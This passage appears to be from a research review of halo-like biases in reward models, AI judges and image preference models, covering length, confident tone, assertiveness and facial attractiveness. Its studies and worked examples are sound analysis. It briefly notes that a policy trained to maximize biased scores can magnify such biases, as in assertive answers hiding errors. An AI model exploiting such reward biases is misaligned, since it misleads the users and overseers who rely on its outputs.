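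Both explanations predict that an irrelevant feature can change a score. In principle, a test could tell them apart by using a feature that was equally common among good and bad responses in the training data. Training would not have taught the judge a shortcut based on that feature, but the feature might still change the score by affecting the judge's general impression. Outsiders cannot run this test on most AI judges because they do not have the training data.

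Both explanations also predict a larger effect when the scorer cannot easily check the quality being scored. According to two earlier reviews of human ratings cited by Michela, halo error should be smaller on concrete questions, such as those about counts and amounts. In one set of course evaluations, students' answers about whether they could see, hear and find a seat partly reflected the room's actual capacity. A general impression can more easily influence answers about whether an explanation was clear.

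In an experiment that Michela also describes, Serra and McNeely asked students how likely it was that their instructor had a pet tiger, or tears with magical healing powers. The combined answers to such questions correlated at 0.23 with the students' overall rating of the instructor. Some students may choose high numbers throughout a questionnaire, so the general impression may not explain the whole correlation. A learned shortcut would also matter more on hard questions, because a scorer that cannot tell whether a proof is correct has little to rely on except features such as tone. A larger effect on hard questions therefore does not favour either explanation.

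The correlations between marks can also help a little in telling the explanations apart. A general impression pushes all the marks in the same direction, so it should increase the correlation between every pair, whereas a learned shortcut can push marks in opposite directions. Suppose formal wording raises an AI judge's mark for accuracy and lowers its mark for originality, with a weight of 0.5 in each case. If wording and the two true qualities are unrelated and each have a variance of 1, the marks will correlate at −0.25 / 1.25, or −0.2. A general impression cannot produce this negative correlation. However, uniformly high correlations would not rule out a shortcut, because the judge may have learned from human reviews in which all the marks tended to agree.

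If one mark influences the next, scoring each quality in a separate prompt should reduce the excess correlation between marks. An AI judge that writes several marks in one answer has the earlier ones in its context, so it can easily make the later ones consistent with them. Separate prompts remove that influence but leave the irrelevant feature in the response, so a shortcut that depends on the feature should affect each mark about as much as before.

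This test is also not fully decisive. An AI judge could have learned that marks in the same report usually resemble one another, and separate prompts would weaken the resulting correlation too. Or it could form a new general impression each time it reads the response, and some excess correlation would remain. Measuring the cue effect and the correlation in the same experiment would help. If separate prompts lower the correlation but barely change the cue effect, the marks were probably influencing one another, and the irrelevant cue was also affecting each mark directly.

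The predictions about reports and warnings apply only to AI judges, since a standard reward model produces only a number. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the halo effect depends on people being unaware of it, reasoning that people who could judge each attribute independently would surely do so. Most students in their experiment denied being influenced, and a warning did not prevent the effect in a later experiment by Wetzel, Wilson and Kort.

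An AI judge might also fail to mention an influence for an unrelated reason. Its explanations resemble the ones people write, and people who explain a mark for accuracy usually discuss the facts and not the layout. A failure to mention layout would therefore be consistent with either reason. A warning might work better on an AI judge than on people, since developers train language models to follow instructions, but the judge could also overcorrect and penalize the feature. Neither result would reveal much about where the bias came from.

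The explanations differ most clearly on the direction of the cue effect. If the scorer forms a general impression, a feature that people like should improve that impression and raise the score. A learned shortcut can move the score either way, and should lower it if responses with that feature usually lost in the training comparisons.

For example, suppose people like friendly openings, and researchers train two reward models from the same starting point. The friendlier response usually wins in one model's training comparisons and usually loses in the other's, and the responses are otherwise of the same quality. If the models learn a shortcut, they should favour opposite kinds of opening, whereas if they rely on a general impression, both should favour friendliness, although enough training on comparisons where friendliness loses could presumably overcome it. The initial language model might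 already have acquired such an impression from human writing, so researchers would also need to measure its preference before training on the comparisons.

Such experiments are most informative when the training data favour the opposite of what people prefer. If a scorer favours a feature that people like, it may have learned the preference from annotators' choices. But if it marks down an irrelevant feature that reliably raises people's marks for the same quality, the general-impression explanation has made a wrong prediction.

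Researchers need evidence from people to decide which features count as liked. Confidence is a plausible candidate. Michela describes confident delivery as part of many students' idea of good teaching, and reports an experiment in which students learned more from active-learning classes than from traditional ones but rated them lower. That experiment changed the whole style of teaching, so it does not isolate the effect of confidence. In a better test, people would rate the accuracy of answers that differ only in how confidently they are worded, and the scorer would then rate the same answers.

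The prediction also needs a limit, because people may not reward an attractive feature that is relevant to what they are judging, as with Sigall and Ostrove's swindler. If a scorer penalized a cheerful tone in a condolence message, that would not be evidence against the halo explanation, because the tone affects how good the message is. It would be evidence against the explanation if the scorer marked a chemistry answer as less accurate because of its cheerful tone, while people marked the cheerful version as more accurate.

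## How a reward model learns to score length and confidence

A reward model can learn to favour long responses even if its annotators never cared about length. This can happen when better responses in the training data tend to be longer and the model cannot judge quality perfectly. Length then provides information about quality that the model would otherwise lack, so the model learns to give length some weight.

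### A worked example

Suppose quality and length each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5. The annotators judge only quality and make no mistakes. The model has an exact word count, but its measure of quality is the true quality plus random noise with a variance of 1. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the model predicts quality directly, rather than choices between pairs, and uses the weights that minimise its average squared error.

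If ρ is the correlation between quality and length and v is the variance of the noise, those weights are:

weight on measured quality = (1 − ρ²) / (1 + v − ρ²)

weight on length = vρ / (1 + v − ρ²)

With ρ at 0.5 and v at 1, the model puts a weight of 0.75 / 1.75, or 0.43, on measured quality and 0.5 / 1.75, or 0.29, on length. If two responses are equally good and one is a standard deviation longer, the longer one scores 0.29 points higher on average.

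The weight on length is 0 if quality is measured without noise (v = 0), because the measure then already contains everything that length could add. The weight is also 0 if length and quality are uncorrelated. If better responses tend to be shorter, with a correlation of −0.5, the weight is −0.29 and the model penalizes length. Noisier measurement makes length matter more. With ρ back at 0.5 and v at 3, the weight on length rises to 0.40 and the weight on measured quality falls to 0.20.

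Using length makes the model more accurate while length and quality are correlated. Its average squared error is 0.43, compared with 0.50 for a model that ignores length. Its error rises to 0.59 if length and quality become unrelated, and to 0.76 if the correlation reverses. The error of the model that ignores length is 0.50 in all three cases.

If annotators like long responses and judge each one by its quality plus h times its length, the model's weight on length is h higher than the formula gives. When length and quality are uncorrelated, the weight is therefore h instead of 0. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by training a model on data without that correlation, which should remove a learned shortcut but not a preference that came from the annotators.

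Developers can count how often the longer response won, but they cannot observe true quality. If annotators favour longer responses, and developers select data in which length does not predict their judgements, the longer responses in those data must be slightly worse on average. If h is 0.5, quality and length would have to correlate at −0.5. If v is 1, the model would still put a weight of 0.21 on length, even though the data looked balanced.

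### Learning from pairs of responses

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse models that learn from choices between pairs. They study direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and show that their analysis also covers standard reward models. When differences in score are small, and there is one feature for quality and one for length, their solution makes the weight on length proportional to:

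(average squared quality gap) × (average length gap) − (average product of the two gaps) × (average quality gap)

Moya and colleagues conclude that a reward model's weight on length is "generically" nonzero if chosen responses are longer than rejected ones on average, or if the gaps in length and quality are correlated. Each gap is the chosen response's value minus the rejected one's.

An important exception occurs when annotators choose by quality alone and the expected gap in length is proportional to the gap in quality. The two terms then cancel and the weight is 0, as in the noise-free case of the worked example. They no longer cancel if the model's measure of quality is noisy, if annotators like length, or if length and quality are related in a more complicated way, for instance because extra length helps only up to a point.

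Length can gain weight early in training even when its final weight should be 0. The first updates raise the weight on any feature that is more common in chosen responses, and later updates have to lower it again if the feature is irrelevant. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues in which only relevant features affected the choices, the weights on irrelevant features overshot and then drifted down, but were still above the predicted level after 15,000 steps. If training stops early, a reward model could therefore keep a shortcut that longer training would have removed.

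Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to choose between invented hotels. The better hotel depended on features such as price, distance and star rating. In the training data, irrelevant details such as lobby size and number of employees had a 0.99 correlation with quality. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar data, 74% when the researchers removed the correlation and 64% when they reversed it. The experiment used no human annotators, so a human preference for the irrelevant details cannot explain the result. However, the correlation was much stronger than any plausible correlation between length and quality.

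More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the work, describes a neural network that scored about 25% when the researchers reversed the correlation, whether it had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000.

To counter this, they add pairs of equally good responses that differ in irrelevant features, and pick each winner at random. Suppose a model scores the longer response in such a pair one point higher. As in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, a win for the shorter response narrows the gap nearly three times as strongly as a win for the longer one widens it. Random winners therefore shrink the weight on length but leave the weight on quality largely unchanged, because the two responses are equally good. Adding these ties raised the hotel model's accuracy to 83% when the correlation was absent and 87% when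 it was reversed, without lowering accuracy on ordinary data.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) found in *Selective Tie Learning* that carefully chosen ties achieve similar reductions with fewer pairs. Someone still has to decide which responses are equally good, and a judge who is impressed by length will sometimes decide wrongly. Ties also reduce the weight on length whether that weight came from a correlation or from the annotators' preferences, so their success does not help identify the cause.

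### How the training data affect style bias

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) was an early study of length bias. According to *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), it found that annotators chose the longer response 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets. Reward models trained on such data turned this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score.

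In the worked example, quality correlates with length at 0.5, but the model's score correlates with length at 0.66, because the score contains the whole effect of length and only part of the variation in quality. With a noise variance of 3, the score's correlation with length is 0.79. Noise would also amplify a preference that came from the annotators, so amplification alone doesn't show why a model favours length.

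Wang and colleagues tested the role of the data more directly by changing how much each training pair counted. They first trained a reward model on a public set of comparisons and tested it on RM-Bench, which contains right and wrong responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold text. The right response has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs and the less elaborate style in Hard pairs. The model picked the right response in 87.6% of Easy pairs but 42.4% of Hard pairs, which is worse than guessing.

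The researchers then estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would affect these results, chose weights that should reduce the style bias, and retrained the model from the same starting point. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on Easy pairs, while overall accuracy barely changed. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. Both runs used the same annotator choices, so the change came from the weights.

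This is good evidence that the training data largely determine how strongly a reward model favours elaborate style. The weights Wang and colleagues calculated for this model also reduced the bias in a smaller and a larger model of the same family, which suggests that the weights reflect something about the data. Some bias remained, which might have come from the annotators or the initial language model, or removing it might have required a stronger change in the weights.

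### Padding and hedging in five reward models

The tests by Fein and colleagues mentioned earlier measured the effects of both length and confidence on the same reward models. For the length test, they had a language model attempt each school maths question 100 times and took one right and one wrong solution of similar length. The same model then rewrote the right solution to be at least two or three times as long. The table shows how often each reward model scored the right solution above the wrong one, and how many percentage points its accuracy fell when the right answer was hedged, averaged across the four sets of questions.

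| Reward model | Concise right solution | Wordy right solution | Average loss from hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 |

The older model was no better than chance when the two solutions were similar in length, so its 83.7% on wordy solutions came almost entirely from a preference for length. In the worked example, a model with a very noisy measure of quality behaves the same way. The three Skywork models share a training procedure but started from different language models, and all three did worse on wordy solutions. This also suggests that the data matter more than the starting model, although three models from one developer are a small sample.

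A reward model can learn to use a confident tone as a shortcut, just as it can with length. But noise alone does not explain why the model that was worst at the maths lost the least from hedging. If the shortcut explanation is right, tone must have been less informative in that model's training data, which Fein and colleagues did not examine.

The results for length and hedging are also hard to explain by a single preference for long, confident answers. The older model strongly rewarded wordiness but only mildly penalized hedging, while the newer models penalized both.

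### What the newer models' dislike of padding shows

The fifth prediction is that a general impression should raise the score of an answer with an irrelevant feature that people like. The newer models penalize padding, which fits a learned shortcut. This contradicts the prediction only if people would have rated the padded solutions more highly, and Fein and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate them.

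Ordinary preference data cannot show whether padding makes people judge an answer to be more correct, because the longer responses may have contained more useful material. A better experiment would show people the same maths solutions with and without padding and ask them to rate the correctness of each.

The four newer models seem to penalize this kind of padding rather than length in general. On RewardBench2, their scores still had a positive correlation with length, between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for the older model. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, since longer responses can be better. When Fein and colleagues generated 64 ordinary answers to each of a set of maths questions, the newer models' scores had almost no correlation with length among answers to the same question.

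That penalty might partly reflect real flaws. The language model was instructed to add explanation and context when rewriting, and it could have introduced mistakes or tedious repetition. This would not justify preferring a wrong solution, but a reward model that cannot verify the arithmetic might treat a rambling explanation as a sign of poor reasoning. Wang and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence for the shortcut explanation because they changed the weights on the training data and observed the effect, though the change reduced the preference for elaborate style without reversing it.

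### Removing a bias from a trained model

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove these biases without retraining the model. A reward model's internal state is a long list of numbers. For length, they averaged these lists separately over wordy and concise solutions, and took the difference between the averages as the direction in which wordiness moves the state. They then subtracted the part of each response's state that lay along this direction and computed the score from what remained.

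A reward model usually computes its score as a weighted sum of these numbers. In that case, the subtraction always brings the average score gap to zero on the pairs used to find the direction, whatever caused the gap. Testing the method therefore requires checking whether it works on other responses and whether it damages the model's judgement.

For length, the method worked well in most of the models. Accuracy on wordy solutions rose in three of the newer models, from 67.5% to 75.9%, 71.0% to 81.4% and 56.2% to 75.5%. Skywork-Llama-8B's gain was small and statistically insignificant. The older model's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 46.6% because it could no longer rely on length. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

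Removing the direction for hedging reduced the average loss on hedged right answers from 22.6 points to about zero. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B had scored the direct version of a right answer above the hedged one more than 98% of the time, whether or not it had ranked that answer correctly without the hedge. After the removal, it did so 65.4% of the time when it had ranked the answer correctly and 33.7% when it had not. The model's internal state evidently held some information about which answers it was likely to get right, but the penalty for hedging had masked it.

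Fein and colleagues also found a bias towards answers in particular positions in a list of options. Removing the relevant directions reduced this bias in some models. They then trained a simple classifier for each feature to recognise it from a model's internal state. After they removed one direction, the classifiers could barely distinguish hedged answers from direct ones or identify where the right option had appeared in the list. Wordiness remained somewhat easier to recognise, especially in the smallest Skywork model, so a single direction had not captured everything about length in that model.

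Agreement with the user was much harder to remove. When the user suggested a wrong answer, reward models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model, even on questions where they ranked the right answer first without a suggestion. Removing the direction for agreement also removed useful agreement. On one set of questions, the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B followed wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but the rate at which right suggestions corrected its mistakes also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

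The fifth bias was a weak preference for or against text typical of particular language models. Fein and colleagues argue that removing one direction cannot eliminate this bias either, because the style is closely tied to the content. Whether a bias can be removed this way is weak evidence of where it came from, since a learned shortcut could be closely tied to useful information, and a general impression might be easy to isolate.

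### What correcting for length costs

Length is sometimes relevant, so correcting for it can remove useful information along with the bias. Fein and colleagues cite Bu and colleagues' observation in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025) that existing corrections often go too far and lead to poor performance later.

The worked example shows how a correction can go too far. Developers might want equally good responses to get the same score on average whatever their length, or they might want scores to have no correlation with length across all responses. These goals conflict when better responses really do tend to be longer:

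| How the model treats length | Weight on length | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it to predict quality | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Ignores it | 0 | 0.50 |
| Makes scores uncorrelated with length | −0.21 | 0.68 |

A reward model that ignores length still gives longer responses higher scores on average, because they are better on average. To make the correlation between length and score zero, the model has to penalize length enough to cancel this advantage in quality. It then scores a longer response below an equally good shorter one.

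Something similar seems to happen with a correction by Huang and colleagues, which estimates how a reward model's scores vary with length and subtracts that variation. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) applied it to the reward model FsfairX. Accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs rose from 49.8% to 80.1%, but accuracy on Easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 59.6%. The model had gone from favouring elaborate responses to favouring plain ones, and its overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

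A simple penalty per character did better, with 59.6% on Hard pairs, 82.4% on Easy pairs and 73.0% overall. The penalty's size was fixed in advance, so it was not meant to remove all the variation associated with length. However, policies trained on choices made with either correction tended to win fewer comparisons than policies trained with the original scores.

A correction can also work across a whole dataset but fail for individual prompts. Fein and colleagues found that the Huang method reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled responses to many prompts. But when they compared responses to the same prompt, four of the five reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, up from one before. On maths questions, the same method pushed the newer models towards longer answers. A reward model used to select the best response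 compares responses to the same prompt, so the pooled figure can be misleading.

Shinoda and colleagues propose a more targeted method, which identifies the internal units whose activity most closely follows length, bold text and other stylistic features, and replaces their values with typical ones. This avoided most of the losses on Easy pairs but helped much less on Hard pairs. Accuracy on Hard pairs fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for FsfairX and rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for a second reward model.

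In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to separate content from style during training. They measure how well another model can reconstruct the prompt from the response, on the theory that padding and flattery reveal little about what the user asked. Using this measure in training raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench2, from 83.2% to 86.8%. The measure can help distinguish a response from a restyled copy, but it was no better than chance at telling preferred responses from rejected ones, so it only supplements the annotators' choices.

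In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the reward model's internal state into two parts and compute the score from only one. They train the other part to contain nothing that predicts annotators' choices. They report that this makes scores less sensitive to length, but the reason is not obvious. If length predicts the choices, this training should push information about length into the part that determines the score. A method cannot identify irrelevant predictors from the choices alone, so it needs other evidence, such as pairs of equally good responses.

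Correcting for confidence involves the same trade-off between removing a bias and keeping useful information. In another experiment, Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to right answers and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. They then measured the correlation between a model's preference for high confidence on a question and its ability to answer that question correctly. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the directions for confidence raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the same correction lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13. That model's preference for confident statements had depended partly on whether it could identify the right answer, and the correction removed much of that information. A correction half as strong left its correlation almost unchanged.

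## How annotators' halo errors pass into reward models

A reward model can also favour a feature because its annotators did. In the worked example, annotators who liked long responses added exactly that liking to the model's weight on length. If the liking is a halo error, research on human raters could help to predict a reward model's bias even if the model has nothing like a general impression. The argument needs four claims to be true:

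1. Annotators make halo errors when they judge the output of AI systems.
2. The errors mostly lean the same way, so they do not cancel out across annotators.
3. The errors change the choices that developers use as training data.
4. A reward model trained on those choices reproduces the errors.

Researchers have mostly tested these claims separately, on different people and different material, so the evidence is better for each claim than for the whole chain.

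### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident manner hides mistakes from annotators. They knew of no earlier work on this question for AI output. Five language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. For some responses, the model had a hidden instruction to be assertive, as if it knew the topic very well, and for others, to be cautious and uncertain. Two more instructions varied the complexity of the language, and the remaining responses had no style instruction.

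One group of crowdworkers checked the 1,500 responses for errors, with instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. A second group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers checked 300 of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding responses in which the model refused to answer.

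| Style instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found factual errors in about twice as many assertive responses as cautious ones, but the crowdworkers reported them in less than a third as many assertive responses as cautious ones. The pattern was similar for responses that misrepresented information in the request, such as an article to be summarised. The researchers found this error in 19.3% of assertive responses and 14.6% of cautious ones, while the crowdworkers reported it in 2.6% and 8.5%.

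However, the instructions changed more than the tone. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, and the mistakes in assertive ones may have been harder to spot. The researchers' figures are also rough, because their 300 checks covered five styles, with about 60 responses each, and every rate in the right-hand column is based on fewer than 20 errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing for and could presumably recognise assertive responses. Still, the tenfold gap between the two groups on assertive responses is too large for these problems to explain easily.

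Ratings of assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of overall quality. Hosking and colleagues point out that the influence could run in either direction, because a good response may seem more assertive. Different people gave the two ratings, so no single rater's impression can have shaped both, but the raters could have shared a bias. Responses in the cautious style received the lowest quality ratings, which suggests that tone had some influence. But models instructed to be cautious also refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% without that instruction, which may explain some of the low ratings.

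An attention check from the same project revealed an error closer to what Thorndike meant by a halo error. In some pairs, one of the responses was the model's answer to a different prompt. This made it irrelevant to the request but no more likely to contain factual errors, and annotators had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. They correctly marked the mismatched responses as less relevant, but also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them.

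Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators quickly decided a response was bad and then expected to find errors in it. This is the general-impression explanation, but the annotators' reports of repetition, refusals and bad formatting barely changed. Refusals are easy to recognise, and annotators agreed much more closely about them than about factual errors (0.94 against 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). A general impression could therefore have influenced the factual judgements more easily. Alternatively, some annotators may have confused the criteria, and counted a recipe as factually wrong because the user had asked for a news summary.

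### Changing only the confident words

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, altered much less of the text. They showed each of 800 online workers a single AI-generated explanation of a moral verdict about a picture and a short scenario. Some explanations were sound, while others left out a step, contradicted themselves or invented a detail. The researchers also randomly varied the tone by swapping individual words, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in hedged versions and "definitely" and "obvious" in confident ones.

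After a hedged explanation, 50.4% of participants said the reasoning contained an error, compared with 47.0% after a neutral explanation and 40.5% after a confident one. If anything, an unjustified "definitely" should have given them another reason to object. The percentages appear to include the sound explanations, 15.5% of which participants wrongly flagged, so the drop may partly reflect fewer false alarms. The experiment also concerned moral reasoning about pictures, where mistakes are harder to check than a wrong date or sum. Even so, it supports the earlier result, and its change of tone was much cleaner.

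Tone made almost no difference to how much participants agreed with the verdict or said they would trust the system. This fits poorly with the general-impression explanation, which predicts that a confident tone will raise all the ratings together. A simpler account is that people check less carefully for mistakes when an explanation sounds confident. This is still a halo effect under the broad definition used here, because tone shifted a judgement of correctness to which it was unrelated.

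### Whether annotators' errors lean the same way

Annotators seem to be too generous to long answers more often than they are too harsh. Lamparth and colleagues cite several studies, using different ways of collecting preferences, in which annotators tended to choose the longer response. If the annotators were evenly split between the two errors, their individual mistakes would have little effect on a reward model.

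Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, measured this preference in PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. They compared responses to the same prompt and controlled for which model wrote each one. A response one standard deviation longer received 5.6 more points out of 100, the largest difference for any feature they measured. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, and language typical of refusals and disclaimers subtracted 2.1.

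Participants also rated how "factual and informative" their favourite response was, and length predicted this rating better than any other feature. The density of numbers and names, which Chen and colleagues intended as a measure of factual content, hardly predicted it. This looks like a halo error, but longer responses may also be more informative. The median response in PRISM had only 57 words, so an extra sentence would often have added something useful.

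In written comments, 24% of participants also asked for a longer or more detailed response at least once, while 7% asked for a shorter one. People who asked for brevity in some conversations gave length less weight in others. The preference for length is therefore at least partly deliberate, and a reward model that picks up the deliberate part is learning what these people want. Although PRISM is good evidence that annotators lean towards length, it is weak evidence that they are making a mistake.

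Inconsistent ratings do not always cancel out either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found many cases in which one person gave very different scores to identical or nearly identical material. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are on a 100-point scale, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings that averaged 13 points lower than those of the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

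The measure itself may produce some of that difference. An annotator who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so consistent annotators will tend to have high averages. The instability may also have a cause other than a halo effect. Still, the result shows that developers cannot assume unreliable judgements average out. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

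### From annotators' choices to scores

Systematic errors affect a reward model differently from random ones. Suppose one response is better than another by one point, so that a careful annotator picks it 73% of the time. If annotators choose at random in a fifth of comparisons, they will pick the better response 68% of the time, and the fitted gap will shrink from 1 point to about 0.78. These random errors make the model less sensitive to quality, but they don't make it favor any irrelevant feature.

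Now suppose two responses are equally good, and an assertive tone raises one's chance of winning from 50% to 53%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses a shift of this size as an example. The Bradley–Terry formula converts it into a reward advantage:

ln(0.53 / 0.47) = 0.12

If the same shift occurs in many pairs, the reward model can learn to give every assertive response about 0.12 extra points. Collecting more choices from the same annotators will only make that estimate more precise. The advantage is small, but training a policy to maximize the scores can magnify it, as in the earlier example of a confident phrase.

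*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to tracing a bias from annotators' choices to a reward model's scores, because it examined both a reward model and the comparisons used to train it. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, so annotators chose about 47% of the texts that contained a hedge. Expressions of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, and annotators chose plain statements over them somewhat more often than the reverse.

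The reward model had the same order of preference. The researchers used it to score answer openings, such as "I think it's", for questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The matching order is more informative than a shared dislike of hedging would be, because if annotators were simply impressed by confidence, the emphatic openings would be expected to come first.

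The size of the model's penalty is harder to interpret. If the Bradley–Terry formula held for these openings, the gap of 5.9 points would mean that annotators prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time, but their actual choices were far more balanced. However, the test used fragments without answers, whereas a hedge in the training data was usually one phrase in a longer text. The annotators' choices may also have been correct, since people and language models often hedge when they do not know the answer. In that case, the reward model learned a shortcut from accurate labels rather than from halo errors.

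Reward models can also have biases that most people do not share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how reward models, AI judges and people evaluated responses that differed in features such as length, structure, jargon and vagueness. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations overall, and in more than half of those involving jargon or vagueness. These features were not equally common in the chosen and rejected responses in the training data, so the models could have learned them as shortcuts. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) identifies the language model that developers start from as another possible source of bias.

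A reward model is usually tested on how well it predicts annotators' choices that it has not seen, and this test cannot reveal errors that the model shares with its annotators. *AltRA-Test* (2026) makes the same point about AI judges: a judge that repeats people's errors agrees with them and so passes. A reward model that overlooked the mistakes in assertive answers would even predict the choices of the crowdworkers Hosking and colleagues recruited more accurately. Only an outside standard, such as the researchers' own fact-checking, would expose the problem.

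### Attractive faces and image quality

Developers of image generators also train reward models on people's choices, and call them preference models. Much like the classic halo experiments with photographs, *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) investigated whether an attractive face makes people, and then these models, rate a picture more highly.

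In their experiment, 47 participants each ranked 20 sets of four faces. The researchers told them that all the pictures were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Some ranked the pictures by "image fidelity/quality" and others by their own aesthetic preference. They then rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face was. To keep differences between real and generated images out of the analysis, the researchers compared only the two real photographs in each set.

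Participants tended to give the higher rank to the photograph of the person they found more attractive, whether the instruction asked about fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). Each p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if attractiveness and rank were unrelated. Asking about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference weakened the link (p = 0.028 for the difference) but did not remove it, so the wording can reduce the bias.

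Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so putting a picture first may have inclined them to call the person attractive. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A sharper or better-lit photograph could also make its subject look more attractive, which would produce the same correlation without any halo error. Using attractiveness ratings from other people would solve the first problem but not the second.

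Attractiveness is also arguably relevant to an aesthetic preference. A participant who likes looking at beautiful faces and ranks them first has followed that instruction correctly, so only the result for fidelity is clear evidence of a halo error. The distinction also matters for the preference models, because their developers gave annotators different instructions. Annotators for Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore, were told to click on the image they personally preferred. If PickScore favours attractive faces, it may have learned people's tastes accurately, and the bias becomes an error only when someone uses the score to measure image quality.

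The researchers also used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard. Public leaderboards often rank image generators by Elo rating, a system from chess in which competitors gain points when they win and lose points when they lose. The simulation paired the less attractive real faces, with an average attractiveness rating of 34, with the more attractive generated ones, which averaged 68. Over 10,000 runs, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons.

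When the researchers instead chose more attractive real faces and less attractive generated ones, the real faces led by only 12 points. The attractiveness gap was also much smaller in this version, at 10 points instead of 34, so the two comparisons are not symmetric. Under the fidelity instruction, the generated faces were still slightly ahead, although the researchers assumed that real photographs were at least as good. The simulation shows that attractiveness could distort a leaderboard, but it used hand-picked pairs and does not measure how much this happens on real leaderboards.

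### How preference models score attractive faces

To test the preference models, Mannering and colleagues took 100 photographs and used an image editor to strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time, such as age, hair colour or attractiveness. They made four edits of each photograph for each of 40 attributes, which gave 16,000 images. They then measured how closely each model's scores followed the strength of the edit.

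| Preference model | Correlation with attractiveness | Rank among 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

For MPS, a pointy nose had the same correlation after rounding. ImageReward is the exception. It was trained on data from annotators whose instructions emphasised fidelity, harmlessness and how well the image matched the text. In the experiment with people, asking about fidelity also weakened the effect. We would expect this pattern if the models' bias comes from annotators' judgements, though ImageReward's instructions are not its only difference from the other models.

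An edit intended to change attractiveness may also smooth the skin, make the person look younger or leave fewer visible flaws in the image. The researchers therefore also tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs, which its training data had included. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two collections. People who had no part in the ranking experiment labelled these collections, so that experiment's question order cannot explain the result. When the researchers used all the labelled attributes together to predict HPSv3's scores for one collection, attractiveness was the most useful predictor.

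A correlation of 0.35 means that attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. Real photographs avoid the image editor's flaws, but they do not hold everything else constant, because attractive people may also have better lighting, make-up or photographers. The edited images and the real photographs have different weaknesses, so it is reassuring that both show an effect in the same direction.

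### What the two control scorers rule out

Mannering and colleagues ran the same edited images through CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a caption, and the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, which scores visual appeal. Neither was trained on preference comparisons. Attractiveness was not among the five attributes most strongly correlated with either model's scores. CLIP's scores were lower for heavy make-up and lipstick, and the aesthetics predictor's scores were higher for blond hair.

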